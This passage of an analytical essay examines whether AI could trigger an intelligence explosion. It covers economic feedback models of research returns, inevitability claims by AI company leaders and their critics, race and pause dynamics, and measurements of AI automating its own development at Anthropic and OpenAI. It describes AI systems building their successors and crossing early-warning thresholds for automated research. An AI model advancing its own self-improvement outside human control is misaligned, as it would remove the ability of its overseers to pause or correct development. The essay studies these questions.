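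Ord thinks it very unlikely that people or machines could make the rounds of improvement arbitrarily short. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the first stage of training a model, takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The short rounds cover only a small part of what makes a system better at AI research, so they would soon run out of improvements if the rest stayed the same.

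He therefore thinks it plausible that progress is exponential while people do the research, speeds up as automation shortens the rounds, settles into a much faster exponential when they can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. A forecaster could fit Kurzweil's exponential or Modis's S-curve to parts of this path.

His results also partly answer Chalmers's worry that rescaling a measure of intelligence can change the conclusion. If a measure goes to infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm. An infinite score may still mean little, however. For example, if *A* is the average time between a system's mistakes on one kind of task, it becomes infinite when the system stops making them.

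An explosion could still bring very rapid progress. Ord notes that AI research running ten times as fast would bring a decade's progress every year, even if the shape of the curve stayed the same.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Most published estimates are of the ratio *λ*/*β*, which researchers also call *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. The ratio is above 1 exactly when Ord's exponent is above 1, but the two numbers differ. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5, for example, the exponent is 1.1 and the ratio is 1.2.

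*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares ways of estimating the returns to research effort. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which works when both have been growing exponentially. The paper's best software data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test every proposed change and record how much stronger the program becomes. The paper converts those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measures research effort by the number of tests.

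The result was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is slightly below the threshold of 1, but the data don't rule out a value above it. Progress was also uneven, with a jump in efficiency in 2020 when the developers added neural networks. Popper's argument suggests that forecasters will miss single large discoveries of this kind.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports median estimates of the ratio above 1 in four other fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. Each estimate depends on a single average growth rate and uses the number of authors publishing in the field as the measure of effort. For the whole American economy, the ratio is only about 0.25 to 0.32. Epoch AI gives the chess result more weight than the other four and concludes that the data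 don't provide strong evidence for an explosion driven by software alone.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the estimate for computer vision and adjust it for the situation they want to forecast, in which AI systems have taken over AI research and the supply of computing power has stopped growing:

| Adjustment | Estimate after it |
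|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training vision systems | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger computers to try new ideas on | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that progress would at first accelerate at about 60 per cent.

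The median is very sensitive to the individual adjustments. The factor of 2 in the second row is a compromise between about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. With everything else unchanged, the median would be almost exactly at the threshold of 1.0 if the factor were 1.7, and about 1.5 if it were 2.5.

Davidson and Houlden's main forecast depends less on this ratio than one might expect. They imagine AI that could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, and they guess that this would immediately make software progress about eight times faster. They also assume that software accounts for half of recent AI progress. An eightfold speed-up that lasted a year would then bring four years' worth of AI progress, even without further acceleration.

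At Davidson and Houlden's median values, the feedback adds little at first, with each doubling taking about 97 per cent as long as the last. The acceleration ends about a sixth of the way to the limit, measured in doublings. They put the chance of more than three years' progress within one year at about 60 per cent, and of more than ten years' at about 20 per cent. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they have little faith in the exact numbers. The eightfold figure comes partly from surveys of AI researchers, one of which had only five respondents.

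### Can better ideas replace computing power?

AI research needs computers both to run artificial researchers and to test their ideas. If extra researchers would be left waiting for computers to test their ideas, adding artificial labour would achieve little while the number of chips stayed fixed. But skilled researchers might find experiments that need less computing.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If researchers' pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, companies that minimise costs will use *σ* per cent more computing power per researcher. When *σ* is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and more of one can largely make up for a lack of the other; when it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits output.

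The difference is very large. Suppose labour grows 900-fold, as in Davidson and Houlden's scenario, while computing power stays fixed, and the formula gives the two equal weight:

| *σ* | Research effort grows by a factor of | For growth to explode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | ideas must get easier to find |
| 0.5 | 2 | ideas must get easier to find |
| 1 | 30 | half of *λ* must be greater than *β* |
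| 2 | 240 | *λ* must be greater than *β* |

With *σ* at 0.5, even infinite labour could only double research effort, so an explosion would require each improvement to make the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this fairly implausible, because progress could then explode even with a constant number of human researchers and no AI labour.

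Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of *σ* for leading AI companies, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. Their estimate of *σ* using raw computing power was 2.58, so labour could easily replace computing power.

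Another version of the model assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the newest models. As models grow, each experiment uses more computing power, so a company with ten times as many chips may not be able to run more experiments than before. In this version the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all. The same data therefore support a possible explosion or almost rule one out, depending on whether researchers need such large experiments.

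The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of large experiments has never changed. It also means that the research computing figures they tried to explain were a third of the training figures they added to help explain them, so the second version's close fit isn't impressive. The first version is also fragile, since a different way of calculating computing prices reduced its estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold.

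Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an earlier argument from Epoch that inputs are often complements in other parts of the economy, and that this should inform expectations about AI, for which nobody had a good estimate. That is a reasonable starting point, but a formula with a low elasticity of substitution (*σ*) can't hold over very large changes, because it limits the gains from computing power as well as from labour. If *σ* were 0.5, a formula fitted with equal weights to a team whose only computer was an abacus would imply that a modern data centre could at most double the team's progress. Bottlenecks may therefore be severe after a sudden change and weaken as researchers reorganise their work.

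In reply to comments on the paper, Whitfill agreed that *σ* might not stay constant. If it started above 1 and later fell below, software progress would take off for a while and then fizzle out.

Eth and Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a fixed stock of chips could support faster and faster research. This works if companies use the savings to run more experiments. But if companies build larger models instead, and useful experiments have to grow with the models, the number of experiments stays the same. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that much therefore depends on whether improvements found on small models also work on large ones.

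### Where history enters the equations

The values of *λ*, *β* and *σ* all come from years when research teams, budgets and computing power grew together, so it is hard to tell which of the three caused the progress. Cost data for solar panels and other products have the same problem.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* shows how much the estimated ratio of software efficiency growth to research effort growth depends on whether computing power counts as an input. In its figures, efficiency grew about 1.3 times as fast as research labour, which suggests a ratio of 1.3 if labour is the only input. But computing power grew about 1.5 times as fast as labour. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort, total effort grew slightly faster than efficiency, and the ratio falls to just under 1. Automation multiplies only labour, which accounts for the other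 third, so the ratio that matters for the feedback loop is about 0.3.

Davidson and Houlden cut their estimate by only a quarter, from 4 to 3, to account for the lack of growth in computing power for experiments. They argued that extra chips had not increased the number of the most important experiments, which are as large as the newest models. A two-thirds cut would lower their final median from 1.2 to about 0.5. But if the most important experiments are that large, Whitfill and Wu's second version is closer to the truth, and extra labour may be of little use without more such experiments.

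Sceptics who rely on the historical record face a similar problem. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell across the American economy. This is strong evidence that ideas get harder to find, but only if the number of researchers drives productivity. Erdil and colleagues tested that assumption on the same data and found only weak evidence for it. The number of researchers and productivity rose so closely together between 1948 and 2014 that the 67 years of data contain about as much information on *λ* and *β* separately as three independent observations would. Anyone who thinks that more researchers bring faster growth therefore needs reasons beyond these data.

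The equations don't use the direction premise (that history or evolution tends towards greater intelligence). For some values of *r*, they predict that progress will slow down.

These models don't depend on the general self-propulsion premise either, but they do depend on conditions that people control. A model that holds computing power fixed doesn't have to assume that budgets keep growing, but somebody still has to pay for the electricity and let the computers run. Davidson and Houlden state that nobody in their scenario pauses the work to understand a new system, check its safety or assess the legal risk. If a government ordered such pauses, Ord's rounds would take longer and the forecast would no longer apply, though this would not refute Davidson and Houlden's equation.

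These forecasters still rely on a continuation premise. Unlike Kurzweil, they expect the rate of progress to change, but they assume that the relationship between research effort and progress will stay much the same when machines supply the effort and the number of chips stops growing. Neither condition held in the years the data come from. Yudkowsky's objection to historical curves therefore applies to these estimates too, and equally to a sceptic who takes the chess figure of 0.83 as a sign that the loop will fade. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* acknowledges that the most important unknown in a related model can't yet be measured and has no historical analogue.

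Ord shows that no finite amount of growth data can establish whether growth leads to infinity unless researchers already know the form of the equation, because what happens later can always offset what happened before. Faster or slower returns over some range are still evidence, and he suggests also tracking how short the rounds have become and how much shorter they could get.

Experiments could separate causes of progress that have changed together in the past. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes randomly assigning computing budgets to research teams, so that computing power varies independently of the other causes. If teams with much less computing power made nearly as much progress, scarce chips would be a weaker objection to the feedback loop.

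## Claims that advanced AI is inevitable, and their critics, 2021–2026

A feedback model of AI research applies only while someone funds the feedback loop and allows it to continue. Some of the people who would run that loop have written that nobody can prevent it. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called the AI revolution "unstoppable". In the next sentence he predicted that smart machines would speed it up by helping people make smarter ones.

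To call advanced AI unstoppable means that it will arrive whatever governments, companies and voters decide. That claim is independent of the prediction about machines that help make machines, which is close to Good's conditional.

### Altman and Amodei in 2024

In *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024), Altman writes that technology brought people from the Stone Age to farming and then to industry, and that an age of AI comes next. He sums up decades of research as "deep learning worked" and says he is confident that people will reach superintelligence, possibly within a few thousand days.

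A few weeks later, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about what AI could do for health, poverty and peace. Near the end, he argues that simple moral intuitions lead towards democracy and the rule of law, and that humanity was already moving that way, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency".

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared the two essays by close reading and found four rhetorical moves in both:

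- Each man distances himself from hype and then engages in it. Amodei says he dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets, but goes on to forecast a doubling of the human lifespan.
- Each presents AI as the next step in a story already under way, so that choices by companies and investors look like history taking its course.
- Each admits that there are risks, but his optimistic forecast stays the same.
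- Each makes his company seem necessary to the future he describes, while hardly mentioning it as a business.

The two companies compete and have good reasons to sound different, so Barkett concludes that their shared position pushes their leaders towards the same style, though imitation may explain part of the similarity. Barkett acknowledges that close reading can show how someone built an argument but not whether readers believed it. The study also has no comparison case, such as a similar company whose leader writes differently. Barkett does not say that the forecasts are wrong.

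Amodei's remark about where humanity was heading is a direction premise about politics. Denying it doesn't weaken his estimate that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, because that estimate depends on how much AI can speed up research. He also rejects the idea that superintelligence would transform the world within days, and lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world and the need for data. Barkett proposes that a concession is real only if it narrows the claims that follow. Amodei's opening disclaimers fail that test, as Barkett says, but the five limits seem to pass it, because they are Amodei's reason for expecting rapid change over a decade rather than within days.

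Altman's sequence of ages comes closer to the direction premise as it applies to technology. But he also writes that the path to the next age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will", all of which people have to supply. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) quotes his warning that if people don't build enough infrastructure, AI will be a scarce resource "that wars get fought over". An investor could reasonably read that as a request for money, which would be hard to reconcile with the idea that the next age is coming anyway.

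### Amodei's stronger claim

By January 2026 Amodei had become more of a determinist. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", or arguably once people controlled fire. He imagines the same story on thousands of worlds, where each species learns to use tools, industrialises, survives nuclear weapons and then builds thinking machines. This is a progress narrative with an uncertain ending, since he thinks some species may not survive the last step.

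His argument that nobody can stop AI is just as strong without the fire and the thousands of worlds. He says that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, that there are trillions of dollars to be made from it, and that if one company or country stopped, its rivals would carry on. This last claim is the competition mechanism Dafoe described, and the argument depends on whether it is true.

Amodei also proposes denying authoritarian countries chips and chipmaking equipment to slow their AI development by a few years. If that would work, the pace of AI depends on political decisions about chips, at least in countries that can't make their own. He calls stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", but his own plan suggests that the difficulty is getting governments to agree.

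### Mechanize and its critics

The start-up Mechanize, which wants to automate all the work in the economy, defends determinism openly. Two of its founders, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, had earlier estimated the returns to research on the chess program Stockfish. The company's essay *The future of AI is already written* (2025), which Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, quotes at length, argues as follows:

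1. People invent things soon after the prerequisites exist. Enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.
2. Societies with no contact invent the same things. When Cortés met the Aztecs in 1519, both peoples had irrigation, cities on a grid, currency and tax officials.
3. So a problem often has only one efficient solution, and societies find it.
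4. People can restrain a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power. They can't restrain one with unique and overwhelming advantages, such as nuclear weapons.
5. AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them, so somebody will build it. "The only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves."

The GPT-4 example is weaker than it looks. Mechanize used the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia to work out when the computing power became available. That revenue reflects what customers decided to buy, so the prerequisite was itself the result of spending decisions.

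Drago, a co-founder of another start-up, disputes the third step by pointing out that the peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but did not build carts. A determinist could reply that carts were less useful there without horses or oxen. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas, which can pull a cart. *No True Scotland*, an essay on the history of innovation, argues that recent societies can teach us more, but that we shouldn't discard surprising cases because they are old or obscure. A few exceptions are compatible with a tendency for societies to converge, which Drago accepts, but they count against a law of convergence.

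Drago also notes that Mechanize narrows its claim from technologies in general to those with a decisive advantage. If the only evidence of a decisive advantage is that people built the technology, no case could count against the claim. A less convincing objection is that Mechanize wouldn't need to recruit anyone if the outcome were fixed. It could still recruit people to bring that outcome about sooner, since it admits that people can affect the timing and might even delay a transformative technology, though not give it up for good.

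That concession matters because a claim of inevitability is not very informative without a date. On the forum LessWrong, senyakk, in *human agency at stake*, agrees that automation is inevitable and argues only that people can still choose who owns it and who benefits. The essay openly appeals to Enlightenment ideas of progress and to laws of history that work independently of individuals. One example is the submarine that Cornelius Drebbel built in 1620, almost two centuries before anyone used such vessels in combat. The essay treats the delay as an accident of history and the outcome as necessary. But if an inevitable technology can arrive two centuries late, then even an inevitable intelligence explosion is no more to be expected in 2028 than in 2228.

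Even a technological determinist may doubt that advanced AI will turn out well. *Water Above the Ocean*, by a self-described "technodeterminist", criticizes Mechanize for spending only a paragraph and a half on why a highly automated world would be good, and for offering no evidence.

Determinists may also doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote about AI systems that build their successors. Matthew Barnett, Mechanize's third founder, replied that "data and compute bottlenecks" stood in the way, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

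### Anthropic's trend and its conditions

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its own systems. It says this trend, "taken far enough, and given enough compute", points to a system that could design its successor without human help, but that this has not happened yet and is "not inevitable". A month earlier, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and co-author of the text, had estimated a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he saw "a technological trend" that would, if anything, accelerate.

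Of the three premises about history, this forecast does not use the direction premise. It doesn't rely on self-propulsion either, since Anthropic names shortages of chips or electricity among the things that could stall progress. The phrasing does make the trend sound as if it moves by itself, but Leo Marx's remedy of saying who acts is easy to apply. The forecast then reads that if AI companies keep handing research to their systems, and investors keep buying enough chips, the systems may become able to build their successors.

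The forecast does need the continuation premise, and Anthropic acknowledges that what happens next depends on "whether the trend continues, and what we choose to do if it does". It considers whether the exponential curves might be S-curves, but thinks this unlikely because "we have not yet seen that curve bend". That evidence supports only a short-range forecast, because rough measurements could easily miss the bend in a process that has reached a tenth of its ceiling. If the length of the tasks AI can do is doubling every four months, exponential growth from a tenth of the ceiling would reach it in about thirteen months.

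A less visible premise is that AI will acquire good research judgement. Anthropic reports that its systems are good at carrying out experiments but still much worse than people at choosing which problems to work on. It suggests that this "research taste" may be another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. This extends a trend from some skills to a different one, which is riskier than extending a trend within a single skill. If AI doesn't acquire research taste, people with AI assistants could still do research much faster, but no system could take over the whole job. Anthropic discusses both possibilities.

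Even a system that could build its successor on its own might not cause an intelligence explosion. Anthropic expects the pace of progress at that point to depend on computing power and on how quickly the systems find more efficient methods. The difficulty of finding those methods might grow faster than the systems improve, which is the question in Good's fifth step.

These writers combine the two claims differently:

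| | Coming whatever people decide? | Would AI then speed up its own development? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Probably | Yes, and it has already begun to |
| Mechanize, 2025–26 | Yes, though the date can move | Barnett sees bottlenecks |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | No | Yes, if the trend continues and there is enough computing power |

### How the belief can feed a race

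Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to pause, and each values the outcomes like this:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| We pause | 10 | 0 |
| We continue | 8 | 4 |

Both companies would most prefer a joint pause. If a company thinks the chance that its rival will continue is *q*, pausing is worth 10(1 − *q*) to it on average, and continuing is worth 8(1 − *q*) + 4*q*. Pausing is better only if *q* is below one third. Two companies that each regard the other as unstoppable will therefore both continue and get 4 each instead of 10. Each will conclude that it was right about the other, even though their forecasts led them both to continue.

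This doesn't happen with every set of values. If getting ahead of a paused rival is worth 12 instead of 8, continuing is better whatever the rival does, and belief in inevitability doesn't affect the choice. So the harm done by talk of inevitability depends on how much each side wants to win. Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, so its choice depends on whether it believes they will. A government that hopes for a lasting military advantage may prefer to continue either way.

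In the first situation, a way to check on the rival lowers *q* and makes a pause possible. Anthropic says such a pause would need several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and somebody to decide when it begins and ends. It warns that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that systems for checking arms treaties took decades to build. But Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that the most advanced systems depend on massive computing infrastructure. Large data centres are hard to hide, even if it is easy to hide what runs inside them.

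Amodei calls the idea that AI must end in disaster "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The belief that nobody can slow AI down may also be self-fulfilling, by discouraging people from developing ways to slow it.

### Technologies that people held back

The AI researcher Katja Grace argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people restrain valuable technologies more often than talk of inevitability suggests. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, made a similar case in *Paths Untaken* (2022). Some of the best-known examples are:

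| Technology | What happened |
|---|---|
| Combining DNA from different species | Scientists paused some experiments in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules after a conference in 1975 |
| Human cloning | Many countries banned it, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 |
| Babies with edited genes | A Chinese scientist announced the first in 2018 and went to prison for it |
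| Nuclear weapons | President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but nine do today |
| Biological weapons | Most countries agreed to a ban in the 1970s, but the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |

Mechanize would answer that most of these offered no decisive advantage. That is fair for cloning, which few people want, but harder to defend for genetic engineering, which might make a country's people healthier or more capable. Grace points out that countries have barely pursued genetic engineering, even without an agreement to avoid it.

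Mechanize cites nuclear weapons in support of its argument, but the example counts partly against it. Dozens of countries could have built nuclear weapons and chose not to, and South Africa dismantled the ones it had. Many of the countries that chose not to build them relied on a nuclear-armed ally instead, and inspections made cheating riskier. But this restraint came after the weapons were invented, and no agreement stopped the United States or the Soviet Union from building their first bombs or tens of thousands more.

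The first developer matters most in an intelligence explosion. If one company's systems could improve themselves very quickly, abstention by forty other countries would help little. The pause in DNA research is a closer precedent than the limited spread of nuclear weapons, because it came early and included the leading researchers. But it was short, and those researchers had much less money at stake than AI companies do.

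The joint pause Anthropic describes would also have to include the leading developers. A company risks little by saying it would join, so such a statement is only weak evidence that anyone will slow down. But the statement makes sense only if developers can choose the pace together. An agreement to pause would be one of Chalmers's defeaters, so anyone forecasting an explosion by a certain date has to estimate how likely such an agreement is.

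### Will AI be like earlier technologies?

Critics of these claims also make assumptions about history. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), two of these critics, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reject technological determinism. They use the title phrase to describe AI today, predict its future and recommend how to treat it. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

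They predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because people and organisations change slowly. When factory owners first replaced steam engines with electric motors, they gained little. The large gains came about forty years later, after factories had been redesigned around small motors on each machine. Hospitals and banks may also have to reorganise before they benefit much from AI, and they have good reasons to be careful.

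The prediction assumes that AI will spread as earlier technologies did, but Narayanan and Kapoor support this assumption by explaining what slows the spread. Their explanation doesn't apply to an AI company that uses its own systems for research, because the company doesn't need permission from outside institutions such as hospitals, and its staff adopt new tools within days. For research, they argue instead that scientists crowd around popular ideas, so many more papers don't necessarily bring faster progress. Thousands of copies of one AI system might crowd around the same ideas even more, or someone could instruct them to work on different ones.

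They also guessed that AI could far outperform well-equipped people at few tasks other than games like chess. Mathematics now looks like another exception, since AI systems have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. This weakens their argument about how capable AI can become, though it doesn't refute their account of how technologies spread.

Other critics focus on motives. In *The Politics of Superintelligence* (Noema magazine, 2025), James O'Sullivan argues that predictions of superintelligence serve the people who build AI by making them seem indispensable and distracting from the harm AI already does. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker describes a faith in salvation through technology that makes the growth of tech companies look like a moral duty.

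They may well be right about this, but it is only a reason to discount what the companies say, not a reason to believe the opposite. A company that profits from a prediction will repeat it whether or not it is true. Becker also points out that exponential trends end, as Moore's law must when transistors approach the size of atoms. But the dispute between Kurzweil and Modis showed that a trend can have a limit without being close to it.

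The psychologist Steven Pinker defends progress but rejects the singularity, which counts against the view that belief in progress leads people to expect an intelligence explosion. In 2008, ten years before he published *Enlightenment Now*, his long defense of progress, he told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He listed domed cities, jet packs and nuclear-powered cars as futures that never arrived. But he listed only failures, and someone could make an equally long list of things that experts dismissed and people now use every day. His better argument, in the 2018 book, is that knowledge comes from testing explanations against the world, which faster thinking alone can't replace. That argument doesn't depend on whether past predictions failed.

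The claim that AI will be like earlier technologies is also incomplete until someone says which technologies and in what respect. The official forecasts for nuclear power were far too high, while Moore's ten-year forecast was nearly right, so the record as a whole supports neither confidence nor dismissal. A useful comparison needs a cause that applies to both AI and the earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor supply one for factories and hospitals. Comparisons with electric motors, reactors or rockets all have the same gap when applied to AI research done by AI, because none of those technologies designed its successors.

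## What measurements of AI-assisted AI research show, 2024–2026

AI systems, unlike reactors and rockets, now do part of the work of building their successors. If researchers could measure how well this feedback loop works, they would not need a theory of history to judge whether it could run away. AI companies have begun to publish such measurements, and a few outsiders have checked them.

People tend to run three findings together when they discuss these numbers:

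- AI does more of the work in AI research.
- AI research goes faster.
- Each improved system is better at making the next improvement.

A law firm could have AI draft all its letters and still take as long to settle a case, because it still has to wait for the court. It could also settle cases twice as fast without its AI systems getting any better at law. An intelligence explosion requires each system to be better at improving the next, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems.

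### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude edit and run code by itself. Edgerton would ask what the engineers could have done without Claude. Anthropic says that some of the work, such as long-postponed tidying-up, would not have happened.

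Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a broader measure in September. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the result on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" means roughly that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. In February, the share of work Claude led was below 1 per cent. By August, Claude at least collaborated with staff on more than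 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

If the 26 per cent took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, since people have to check its work. The measure also relies on Claude to grade its own work. The share rose very fast, from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months, but it can't show whether research is exploding, because it can't exceed 100 per cent however fast research goes.

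### Whether the research goes faster

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because the figure is based on the number of lines of code, regardless of their value. In March it polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent guessed they got about four times as much done with the company's newest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

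There are good reasons to discount such guesses. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer over their tasks with AI tools, though they believed the tools had sped them up. Those tools were much weaker than today's, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey at Anthropic for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

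The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, which is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3.

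METR based this estimate mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

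METR also guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8, and the pace without AI would have been 1.2.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a document published in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

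The gains are smaller on measures closer to finished research. At Anthropic, code per engineer has increased eightfold, output perhaps fourfold by its researchers' own estimate, and progress about twofold.

### From code to finished software

Economists have found the same pattern on a much larger scale. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, as they adopted AI tools between 2022 and 2026. The tools were of three kinds: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. Many programmers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately, so the study compared each adopter with a similarly active programmer from a year earlier. These are the combined effects of all three tools:

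| Output per programmer | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues' explanation is that AI writes code quickly but people still have to review it, combine it and decide when to release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. If the two have equal weight in a stage of production, even an unlimited supply of code would raise that stage's output by only 26 per cent. New apps have also become more common in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps has not risen in any.

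Agents that work alongside a programmer increased the amount of code more than eightfold, but releases rose by only 20 per cent. The amount of code at Anthropic has grown about as much, and this result is a good reason not to read that growth as anything like eightfold progress.

It is a weaker reason to think that AI research has hardly sped up. An AI company doesn't need customers for its research code, and a script written to test an idea can be useful even if it is run once and deleted. Demirer and colleagues had little data on companies' internal software. Anthropic does report that human review of code has become a bottleneck, but it has responded by having Claude review every change too. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's chat service. Hughes saw engineers respond similarly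 to bottlenecks in electricity supply.

### Whether each system is better at improving the next

Anthropic runs a test on each new model that comes closer to Good's argument. It gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't imply that large models can be trained 52 times faster.

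According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI's internal index of recursive self-improvement tests models on a wider range of tasks: debugging research systems, speeding up training, running experiments and improving another model. On this index, GPT-5.6 Sol, launched in July 2026, scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5. Sol also did the post-training (the later stages of training) of a smaller model called Luna from fairly vague instructions. But Luna is less capable than Sol, and Good's argument requires a machine that builds something better than itself.

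OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that no GPT-5.6 model reaches the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI defines that threshold as roughly the effect of giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

On both tests, newer systems are clearly better at research tasks. But every system gets the same tasks, while real researchers face harder problems as they solve the easy ones. A test with fixed tasks measures only how good the designer has become, so it can't settle Good's fifth step or provide a value for *r*, the exponent in the feedback models.

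Progress in research judgement is harder to assess. Anthropic showed its models the work leading up to 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off in an unhelpful direction, and asked what they would do next. A copy of Claude that knew how the session had ended preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 51 per cent of the time, and the suggestion from the best model of April 2026 64 per cent of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. Such a system is useful for a second opinion but couldn't yet replace the researcher.

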